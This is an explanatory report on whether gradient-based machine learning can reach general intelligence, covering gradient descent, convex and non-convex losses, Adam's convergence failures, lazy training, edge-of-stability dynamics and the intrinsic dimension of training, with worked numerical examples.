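# Can gradient-based machine learning reach general intelligence, and is human intelligence itself optimisation?

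## What does it mean to say that machine learning, or a mind, is optimisation?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system acquires its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most current systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, get their abilities from gradient-based learning, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to a very large set of numbers to reduce a measure of error. This is a kind of optimisation, which means searching a set of options for one that scores well on a stated measure.

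Some critics hold that a method that only reduces an error score cannot reach general intelligence. In one version of this criticism, machine learning is merely "convex optimisation in low-dimensional spaces". Defenders answer that human thinking may be optimisation too, and that nobody has measured the limits of human cognition. Several words in this debate have exact meanings in mathematics and looser ones elsewhere, and the argument often depends on which meaning a speaker intends.

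### Gradient descent

A model is a function that turns inputs into outputs. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a label such as "cat"; a language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. What the function does depends on its parameters, also called weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes a neural network's parameters as adjustable numbers belonging to thousands or billions of simple units and the connections between them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a single number called the loss, or objective, such as the average prediction error on the training data.

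For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. *Gradient Descent*, Grillotti's programming tutorial from Imperial College London, gives the rule for one parameter θ as θ ← θ − λ · ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and λ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

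For example, a model with a single parameter w and the loss (w − 3)² does best at w = 3, where the loss is zero, but gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a learning rate of 1, w would jump back and forth between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger rate it would move further from 3 at each step.

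With many parameters, the same trade-off becomes the main practical difficulty. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a loss with two parameters that curves twenty times more steeply in one direction than in the other. The steep direction limits how large a step can safely be, so progress in the flat direction is slow. Even with the best fixed learning rate, gradient descent needs 47 steps to reduce each parameter's distance from the minimum to 1% of its starting value. Large models also need a lot of computation for each exact gradient, which requires a pass through all the training data, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

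### Convex objectives

A function is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Farina (2024), in *The special case of convex functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, offers a bowl as the mental picture. In symbols, for any two points a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t f(a) + (1 − t) f(b).

The left side is the height of the curve at a point between a and b, and the right side is the height of the straight line above that point. The loss (w − 3)² satisfies the inequality. For example, it equals 9 at both w = 0 and w = 6, so the line between them stays at 9, while the curve dips to 0 at w = 3.

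Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Suppose a convex function had a local minimum, meaning a point with no lower points near it, and also a lower point somewhere else. A straight line from the local minimum to the lower point would slope downward, and a convex curve never rises above the line between two of its points. The curve would therefore have points right beside the local minimum that were lower than it, which contradicts its being a local minimum. As a result, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will approach a global minimum from any starting point.

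The function x · cos(πx) between −1 and 2, an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, has a shallow dip near x = −0.3 and a much deeper one near x = 1.1. Gradient descent that starts at 0 with small steps moves left into the shallow dip and stays there. Neural networks also have non-convex losses, but that alone does not make them untrainable. According to course notes from Brown University, gradient descent can find the global minimum of some non-convex functions too.

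All this concerns how hard it is to find the best parameters, not how capable the model is with them. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is a convex problem with a guaranteed solution, but the best straight line may still predict badly. Searching harder would not help, because the model can only represent straight lines.

### Lowering the loss and learning

The aim of machine learning is generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data, rather than a low training loss. Learning theorists distinguish a classifier's empirical error, which is the share of training cases it labels wrongly, from its true risk, which is the probability that it labels a randomly drawn new case wrongly (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). An algorithm can calculate the empirical error but has no access to the true risk.

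A network can classify its training images perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on the correct labels, then trained the same network with the same settings on random labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On images outside the training set, it scored 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing would score about 10%.

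Both runs succeeded completely as optimisation, with identical training error, although the network had learned something about photographs in one and memorised noise in the other. A network flexible enough to memorise random labels could fit the true labels in countless ways, most of them useless on new images, yet training found one that worked. Something in the architecture, the data or the training procedure must favour useful solutions. Whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over others that fit the same data is called inductive bias.

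Nobody has fully explained this bias. Classical theorems guarantee that a model's error on its training data will be close to its expected error on new cases when the class of available models has limited capacity to fit arbitrary data, but these networks do not meet that condition. On newer accounts, training favours simple models among those that fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new cases. Calling machine learning "just optimisation" therefore describes only its best-understood part.

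Generalisation in this technical sense is also less than people expect of a general intelligence. The theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, but a person who moves to a foreign city or takes up a new trade cannot rely on that assumption.

### Procedure and description

"Optimisation" can mean something a system does or a way of describing what happens. Gradient descent is optimisation in the first sense, because the program contains an objective, and the computer calculates its gradient and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Water running into a valley is optimisation only in the second sense. A physicist can predict where the water will end up by describing it as minimising potential energy, but nothing in the water compares one position with another.

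Describing a system as optimising requires an objective, which the observer usually has to supply. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) discusses researchers who give a biological system a task and try to infer from its responses which algorithm it runs. They have to presuppose that the system is optimising for that task, but the vast majority of systems that nobody designed have no objective function to rely on. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly argues that an observer decides to treat a system as if it were an agent with a certain goal, and that another observer might attribute a different goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called treating a system this way the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the stance based only on outward behaviour. It treats the stance as optional and finds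 that, in general, many interpretations will fit the same system.

Describing a mind as an optimiser is almost uninformative if the observer can choose the objective after seeing the behaviour. For example, someone who stays in bed all day could be described as maximising time in bed. The claim that minds optimise is informative only if its proponent names the objective in advance or finds machinery in the brain that carries out the search. Inspecting the brain may not reveal the objective, however. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese by keeping track only of something yellow. Inspecting this mouse's brain would not reveal a goal about cheese.

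*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that natural selection favoured whatever raised fitness, but that the mechanisms it produced in people run by their own internal logic and do not track fitness from moment to moment. The paper uses this to separate people from AI systems, which it claims cannot suspend their optimisation. That conclusion seems hasty, because a machine can also differ from the process that produced it. Gradient descent sets a language model's parameters during training, but it normally isn't running when the model answers questions. The parameters are then fixed, and Erden notes that the model can still adapt to the text it is given.

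### General intelligence

This report's working definition of general intelligence is the ability to do, and to learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. In a machine, this is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defines AGI similarly, as a system that can learn any mental task that a typical human can.

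Bennett (2025) surveys several other definitions in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, without reference to people. François Chollet, an AI researcher, emphasises acquiring new skills, so already having many skills is not enough. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines it as adaptation with limited resources, so heavy use of data and energy counts against a system. Bennett requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, which is much more than most humans manage. He finds "human-level performance" intuitive but centred on our own species, and says part of the problem is that there are too many ways to measure it.

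Much of the disagreement is about purpose. An employer may care only whether the work gets done, while a scientist of learning wants to know how little experience the system needed. A machine trained on a huge amount of experience with every common office task could satisfy the employer but fail Chollet's test, so whether it is true that machine learning will "never reach AGI" can depend on the definition.

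### Four claims

The dispute combines four claims, and the evidence for each is different:

1. Machine learning is convex optimisation in low-dimensional spaces.
2. Therefore it has a ceiling, somewhere below general intelligence.
3. Human intelligence is optimisation too, so the inference from optimisation to a ceiling fails.
4. We do not know the limits of human cognition, so "human level" is a poor yardstick.

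The claim that machine learning is convex and low-dimensional and the claim that it has a ceiling are more independent than either side tends to allow. If the first claim is wrong, a ceiling might still exist for some other reason, and several critics do argue from other premises. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes deep-learning models as big parametric curves fitted to data, which struggle to adapt to novelty. That criticism applies however non-convex the curve is in its parameters. If the first claim is right, concluding that there is a ceiling still requires a further premise about what such a search cannot find.

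If people are generally intelligent and are optimisers in the same sense as machines, they are a counterexample to the claim that an optimiser cannot be generally intelligent. But it is easy to shift from using "optimisation" for a procedure in the machine to using it as a description of the person. Even a sound counterexample would leave open whether gradient descent on the data we have can come close to what people can do. The limits of human cognition are also in doubt, and without a measured standard, neither "machines fall short of us" nor "machines have caught up" has a definite meaning.

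### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling in principle is a level of ability that a method cannot pass however much data and computation it gets. Bui (2025) argues for such a ceiling in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, claiming that AGI cannot emerge from current neural-network paradigms "regardless of scale". Establishing this would require something like a proof, or at least an argument that covers every larger network and every larger dataset, rather than a list of present failures.

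A ceiling at feasible cost is a weaker claim: the method would eventually reach general intelligence, but at a cost no one can afford. Bennett grants that scale will eventually work and adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". Erden makes a similar concession about machines that act in the physical world. A model trained on real-world behaviour might match what language models do with text if it had an equivalent of the internet for real-world interactions, but he doubts that such a dataset will exist soon. Evidence for this kind of ceiling concerns prices and quantities, so it can go out of date when computing gets cheaper or someone finds a way to learn from less data.

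The third kind applies only to the present combination of architecture, objective, data and training method. *The AI Race*, whose subtitle describes current neural-network architectures as a poor basis for AGI, is an example. A limit of this kind may be real, yet a single good modification could remove it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, combined neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. One observer will see this as gradient-based learning getting past a limit, and another as evidence that it needed help from another method.

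## Is modern machine learning convex optimisation?

Part of machine learning is convex optimisation in the strict sense. Besides least squares, this includes logistic regression and the support vector machine, two standard ways of sorting cases into two classes. Each computes a score as a weighted sum of the input features, and the sign of the score decides the class. Let m be the score when the correct class is the positive one and minus the score otherwise, so a large positive m means a confident correct answer. Logistic regression minimises the total of log(1 + e^(−m)) over the training examples. A support vector machine minimises the total of max(0, 1 − m), plus a penalty on large weights. Both loss functions are convex in m, and m is linear in the weights, so they are convex in the weights too. The penalty is also convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so both methods have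 convex objectives.

Language models and image classifiers use a close relative of the logistic loss called cross-entropy. If the model gives scores z₁, …, zₖ to k possible answers and answer c is correct, the loss is log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ)) − z_c, which is convex in the scores. However, training adjusts the weights, and in a network with hidden layers the scores are not linear in the weights. Training all the layers of such a network together is not a convex problem, although training only the last layer with the others frozen is.

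### A network with two weights

The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit. It multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. If the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)².

This loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If it were convex, it could not be above zero anywhere on the straight line between those points. But it is 1 at their midpoint, the origin, so it is not convex.

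The origin is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the origin is not a minimum because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If both weights move together to (t, t), the loss is (t² − 1)², which falls as t moves away from zero. If they move in opposite directions to (t, −t), the loss is (t² + 1)², which rises.

Gradient descent can escape the saddle, but slowly. If it starts at (0.01, 0.01) with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient is tiny at first, and each step increases the weights by only about 20%. After ten steps the loss is still above 0.99, and someone watching it might conclude that training was stuck. The weights take more than 20 steps to reach 0.5, after which they soon approach 1.

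The non-convexity comes from how the network's weights encode its function, not from the function itself. A model with a single weight p and output px can represent exactly the same functions, and its loss, (p − 1)², is convex.

The loss of a larger network is non-convex for a more general reason. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten hidden units therefore has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent arrangements. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights over all the arrangements of the best possible network would produce a network at least as good as the original. But averaging makes all ten hidden units identical, so the layer can do no more than a single hidden unit. The loss can therefore be convex only if nine of the ten units are unnecessary.

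In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-convexity in language models by measuring the curvature of the loss. Curvature in a given direction is positive where the loss bends upwards, as in a bowl, and negative where it bends downwards, as on a hilltop. A convex function has no negative curvature. Across more than 100 training runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, they found negative curvature throughout training. After the first phase of training, however, the strongest negative curvature was at most about a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. The objective is therefore not convex, but where training takes place it is closer to convex than one might expect from the symmetry argument.

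### What deep learning took from convex theory

Much of the theory of stochastic gradient descent assumes convexity. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, set out the standard argument, which follows the distance between the current parameters w and the best parameters w*. A step with gradient g and learning rate η changes the squared distance by

−2η (w − w*)·g + η²|g|².

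If the loss L is convex, (w − w*)·g is on average at least L(w) − L(w*), the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The first term therefore brings the parameters closer to w* while the loss is high, and the second limits the progress. Summing over T steps shows that the average excess loss is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where D is the starting distance and G is a bound on the size of the gradients. The learning rate η that minimises this bound is D/(G√T), which gives DG/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

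The argument uses convexity only once, but it can fail without that assumption. In the two-weight network, a gradient step from (−0.5, −0.5) moves the weights towards (−1, −1), which lowers the loss but takes them further from (1, 1).

Later methods give each parameter its own step size. AdaGrad, which came out of convex theory in 2011, divides a parameter's step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients, so parameters that rarely receive a large gradient take larger steps. Adam, now the most popular method for training neural networks, replaces that sum with a running average that gives older gradients less weight. It also averages the gradients themselves.

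Adam's inventors claimed to prove that it converges on convex problems. In their setting, a learner faces a sequence of convex loss functions and picks a parameter value before seeing each one. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed value in hindsight, and a method converges if its average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) that the proof was wrong and that Adam can fail to converge.

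The failure can occur even when every loss is a straight line. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat in the order 3x, −x, −x. The losses in each cycle add up to x, so the best fixed value is −1. The simplest form of Adam, with no memory, divides each gradient by its own size, so every step has the same length. The slope of 3 moves x one step to the left and the two slopes of −1 move it two steps to the right, so x ends up at 1, the worst possible value.

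Practical versions of Adam have memory, but it does not solve the problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) points out that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used memory settings for which Reddi, Kale and Kumar had already shown that a counterexample exists. The paper constructs counterexamples for every setting, and for newer relatives such as AdamW and Muon. Reddi, Kale and Kumar had proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which never lets the divisor shrink. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) identified a mistake in the proof for AMSGrad and corrected it. Most practitioners seem to have kept using Adam.

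These artificial counterexamples show that Adam, deep learning's most popular optimiser, can fail on an almost trivial convex problem, even though it does well on enormous non-convex ones. They do not show that Adam works badly on language models. Deep learning took algorithms from convex theory, but its success does not depend on that theory's guarantees.

### Why non-convex training works

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points were a bigger obstacle to non-convex training than poor local minima, which were many people's main worry at the time, because saddle points are far more common in high dimensions. A local minimum needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, a point with zero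 gradient in 100 dimensions would be a minimum less than once in 10³⁰ cases. This is only an intuition, because real curvatures are not independent, but they supported the conclusion with results from statistical physics and experiments on networks. They also noted that the plateaus around saddle points can slow learning dramatically and look like local minima, as happens near the origin in the two-weight network.

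Bad local minima exist, especially in small networks. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, trained two-layer networks on just five data points, using stochastic gradient descent from ten random starting points. With eight hidden units, training got stuck in local minima. As they increased the units to 15 and then 50, more runs reached the best possible loss. Overparameterisation, which means having more parameters than the data require, seems to make optimisation easier.

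A second hidden unit shows one way this can happen. With a single unit, any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a barrier where the loss is at least 1. With two units, the output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the loss is zero whenever a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. If the first unit's weights start at (1, 1) and the second's at (0, 0), the second unit can move to (1, 1) while the first shrinks to (0, 0), with the sum held at 1. The first unit can then grow to (−1, −1) while the second shrinks back to (0, 0), again with the sum held at 1, so the loss stays at zero. In 2018, two research groups found similar paths in practical image networks, where curves of low loss joined networks trained from different starting points.

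None of this guarantees that training finds the best parameters. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) shows that a broad class of gradient methods, including Adam, fails with high probability to reach a global minimum in networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). These units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The result is less serious than it sounds, because users need a network to perform well on new cases, and parameters with a training loss slightly above the minimum may do that just as well.

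### Lazy training and feature learning

Training a neural network does become almost convex in one setting, when its layers are extremely wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied the infinitely wide limit in 2018. A wide version of the two-weight network has n hidden units and the output (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x/√n. Suppose n is 10,000 and every weight starts at either 1 or −1. To raise the output for x = 1 by a full unit, gradient descent only has to move each weight by about 0.005. Each weight has to move even less in a wider network.

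When the weights hardly move, the output is almost exactly a linear function of their changes. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so gradient descent can reach zero training loss without getting stuck. The result depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that raises the output for one input also raises it for another. The kernel is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. In the limit of infinite width, it stays constant during training.

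Researchers call this "lazy" training, because the hidden units keep almost exactly the features they had at random initialisation and training only changes how the network combines them. In feature learning, the hidden units change too, so a unit in an image network might begin to respond to edges or fur. The two-weight network does not train lazily from a small starting point. Its tangent kernel for the training example is w₁² + w₂², which grows ten-thousandfold, from 0.0002 at (0.01, 0.01) to 2 at (1, 1).

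Pilanci and Ergen cite experiments in which the lazy account's kernel approximation could not fully explain the success of ordinary neural networks. The convex limit leaves out networks' ability to find their own features, which may be the main appeal of deep learning.

### Are all trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a claim that appears to bring all of deep learning back into convex territory. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input x with each training example xᵢ:

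y = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b.

The kernel K measures similarity, and the coefficients a₁, …, aₘ determine how much each training example counts. As *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes, people usually choose the kernel by hand before training. Finding the coefficients is then typically a convex problem.

Domingos's proof assumes that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so the parameters follow a smooth path. At each moment, the model's output for an input x changes by a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its current tangent kernel with x, multiplied by how strongly the loss depends on the output for that example. Adding up these changes over training gives the final output. Domingos calls the tangent kernel added up along the path the "path kernel" and defines each example's coefficient as an average of its loss terms, so that the final formula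 looks like a kernel machine.

The derivation is correct, but the resemblance is weaker than the title suggests. Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the coefficients and b depend on x, which they do not in an ordinary kernel machine. If the coefficients can change with each input, the formula can express almost any function, so it hardly restricts what a network can do.

The path kernel also depends on training, so nobody can write it down until the network has followed its path, and finding that path is the original non-convex problem. The network's gradients depend on its weights, which training changes. Domingos concludes that these gradients are predefined features, but only the function's formula is fixed in advance. The kernel's ten-thousandfold growth in the two-weight network is a small example of this change. The theorem helps trace a prediction back to training examples, but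 it doesn't show that deep learning is convex or unable to learn new features.

### Exact convex versions of small networks

Pilanci and Ergen offer a better argument for treating modern machine learning as convex optimisation. For a two-layer ReLU network with a standard penalty on large weights, they find a convex problem with exactly the same minimum loss.

Pilanci and Ergen's method works because a hidden ReLU unit is linear once we know which training examples it is active on. It outputs zero on the rest. A finite dataset allows only finitely many of these activity patterns. Pilanci and Ergen list them all and give each pattern its own linear models, with constraints that keep each model consistent with its pattern. A penalty on the size of these models pushes most of them to zero. The resulting problem is convex, and we can convert its solution into the weights of an ordinary network.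 Solving it is equivalent to training the network as long as the network has enough hidden units, and the number required is at most one more than the number of training examples.

This conversion requires listing all the patterns, and their number grows rapidly with the dimension of the data. For 1,000 examples, there are at most 2,000 patterns in two dimensions, but there can be about 5 × 10²¹ in ten. An ordinary colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, so listing them all is infeasible. Pilanci and Ergen therefore used random samples of patterns in some of their experiments. On a task with 106 small images and 12 hidden units, one of these approximations reached a lower loss than stochastic gradient descent, and higher accuracy on new images. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the approach to some two- and three-layer networks for images.

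Pilanci and Ergen get convexity by moving to a space with far more dimensions than the original network, so the phrase "convex optimisation in low-dimensional spaces" doesn't describe their result. Whether ordinary training uses only a few directions is a separate question.

### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

The most surprising evidence for the convex picture comes from training large language models. Developers usually change the learning rate according to a schedule. One popular schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. Another keeps it constant for most of the run and then reduces it to zero in a "cooldown", during which the loss suddenly drops. Developers found these schedules mostly by trial and error.

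*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares real training curves with a theoretical upper bound on the loss in convex problems. The bound had almost the same shape as the loss of a language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop during cooldown. It also correctly implied that the best learning rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for the constant schedule with a cooldown.

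Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to predict the best learning rate for extended training runs. If a developer has found the best rate for 50,000 steps and decides to continue to 100,000, the theory implies that the rate for the extra steps should be 52.5% of its previous value. For an extension to 200,000 steps, it should be 37.5%. In experiments with models of 124 million and 210 million parameters, these cuts improved the loss by around 0.01. The improvement is small, but they estimate that matching it without the cuts would take about 6% more training for the shorter extension and 7% more for the longer one.

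Bu and colleagues found similar patterns at a larger scale. In 240 training runs of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the gap between the loss and its final level shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, as the convex bound suggests. A formula fitted to shorter runs and smaller models gave good predictions for runs about 80 times as long and models 70 times as large. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) that classical convex theory offers no guidance on learning-rate schedules for neural networks.

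Nobody knows for certain why convex theory works so well on a non-convex problem, and both teams say so. One clue is that the proof doesn't need convexity everywhere. Bu and colleagues point out that the convex inequality only has to hold between the points that training visits and the minimum it is heading for. The two-weight network starting at (0.01, 0.01) shows how this could happen. The inequality fails until both weights reach one third and holds from then on. Bu and colleagues likewise found that language models begin to fit the formula only after an early period of training.

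There are also reasons to be cautious about the match. The bound in Schaipp and colleagues' work applies to stochastic gradient descent, but most of the training runs used Adam or AdamW. Bu and colleagues had to fit the constants in their formula to data, because the quantities in the original theory, such as the distance to the best parameters, are unknown or have no clear meaning in a network with infinitely many minima. Their approach also stopped predicting the loss on new data when a model overfitted badly. A convex formula can predict a loss curve, and so be a useful model of training, without the objective being convex.

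### The edge of stability

Other measurements fit the textbook picture of convex optimisation much less well. For a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If the curvature is greater than 2/η, the parameters overshoot by more each time and diverge. The earlier example of (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, which is exactly 2/η when the learning rate is 1, so w jumped back and forth forever. Many convergence proofs assume that the learning rate is small enough to avoid this.

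In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks routinely break the assumption. They trained networks with exact gradients, computed from all the training data, and tracked the largest curvature, which they called the sharpness. It kept rising until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth by increasing amounts. The loss then spiked, as the theory predicts, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around 200, and the loss kept falling overall, despite many small rises.

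When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new, higher threshold. Using steps so small that the sharpness never reaches the threshold makes training much slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

These results also count against the lazy picture, in which curvature barely changes. When Cohen and colleagues simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a common image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. The oscillations are also a problem for Domingos's theorem, which assumes that the parameters follow a smooth path. Domingos left open whether the theorem holds for larger steps.

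When a problem has many minima, the search procedure, including the learning rate, can affect which one the network finds as well as how quickly it gets there. Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum of the two-weight loss, and the sharpness there is 2(w₁² + w₂²). It is 4 at (1, 1) but about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses another simple function and explains mathematically why training on it ends with a sharpness just below the threshold.

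Later work has tried to describe training at the edge of stability without the quadratic approximation. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out the oscillations and derives an equation for the smoother path. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that part of Adam's robustness comes from a higher stability threshold. Averaging past gradients raises this threshold by a factor of 19 when the average uses a common decay rate.

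Language models are harder to analyse because developers train them on small batches of data with adaptive optimisers. Cai and colleagues tested these conditions by taking snapshots during training and simulating what would happen if the loss were exactly quadratic around each one. In many cases, the actual learning rate was close to the largest at which the simulated run remained stable. In one example, raising it by 20% made the simulated run diverge. But training often left this edge of stability after the learning rate fell, and the effect disappeared when batches were small enough.

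The negative curvature caused a separate failure. A quadratic with negative curvature in some direction has no minimum, so unless Cai and colleagues corrected for this, the simulated run eventually diverged at any learning rate, whereas the real training runs stayed stable.

The edge of stability is consistent with parts of convex theory. A convex function can also have sharp bends that make gradient descent oscillate, and the bound that Schaipp and colleagues used doesn't assume a limit on curvature. This may be partly why the bound succeeds where simpler theories fail. The clearest evidence against convexity is still the negative curvature and the symmetry between hidden units.

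### Would convexity be a limit?

If every neural network had a convex objective, the best parameters would be easier to find, but the resulting models would be no less capable.

The two-weight network and the model px represent exactly the same functions, although only the second has a convex loss, so convexity does not in itself limit what a model can do. Pilanci and Ergen show the same for more useful networks. Solving their convex problem produces an ordinary network that is, by the same measure, as good as any that non-convex training could find.

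Even a model that can represent any function of its inputs can be trained by convex optimisation. One example is a table with one adjustable number for every possible input, fitted with a squared-error loss. But the table would be impractically large, and it would not generalise, because training on one input would change only that input's entry.

The critics' argument would be stronger if it were about fixed features. A method that only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features is convex, and it may need an impractical number of features for a task that a feature-learning network could handle with a few. That would limit what the method can do in practice, and mathematicians have proved results of this kind for particular tasks. But the limit would come from the fixed features, and ordinary deep networks can change their features.

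Convex formulas predict the course of training well, but they don't predict how capable the finished model will be. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) fits a 1/√t curve to the training of language models and estimates that the loss would eventually settle at 2.072 for a model with 500 million parameters and 1.887 for one with 2 billion. The same convex rate describes both runs despite their different final losses, and the theory doesn't predict how low the loss of a still larger model could go.

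## Does training take place in a low-dimensional space, and would that limit it?

The phrase "convex optimisation in low-dimensional spaces" also implies that training takes place in few dimensions. Taken literally, this is false of modern networks, because gradient descent moves through a space with one dimension for each parameter, and large language models have billions. But "dimension" has at least three other meanings in machine learning, and in several experiments training has succeeded while adjusting surprisingly few numbers.

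### Four meanings of dimension

A small network that recognises handwritten digits illustrates all four meanings. Its inputs are 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs, one for each digit.

The network has 199,210 parameters, so gradient descent searches a space of 199,210 dimensions.

The data have an intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of independent directions needed to describe them. Each image of a handwritten digit consists of 784 pixel values, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Handwritten sevens differ mainly in slant, thickness and a few other ways. Researchers often picture such data as lying on a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface inside a larger space. The surface of the Earth, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space.

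Training may also use only some of the directions available to it. Someone walking along a straight diagonal road changes both map coordinates, but a single number, the distance along the road, is enough to give their position. Similarly, all 199,210 weights could change during training while moving in only a few hundred independent directions.

Finally, each hidden layer has a width. This network's hidden layers represent every image as a list of 200 numbers.

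These quantities can differ enormously, so showing that one of them is small doesn't show that the others are.

### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how many directions training needs. They computed a network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that converts z into a change in every weight. Gradient descent adjusts only z. If d is 1, the weights can only move along one randomly chosen straight line.

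This can work because a network usually has a vast set of solutions. Li and colleagues gave an example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 independent directions in which the parameters can move from any solution without raising the loss, so the intrinsic dimension of the problem is 1,000 − 990 = 10. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost certainly meet the set of solutions, just as a random plane in three-dimensional space will almost certainly cross a given line.

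Curved sets of solutions are less predictable. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which is one-dimensional in a two-dimensional space, so the same subtraction gives an intrinsic dimension of 1. But half of all straight lines through the origin miss the curve. Li and colleagues therefore had to find the intrinsic dimension of real networks by experiment, increasing d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

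| Task | Network's parameters | Dimensions needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated human walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small colour photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The video game Pong, from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
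| Small colour photographs, fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, which suits pictures. The figures for the three control tasks come from an evolutionary search instead of gradient descent.

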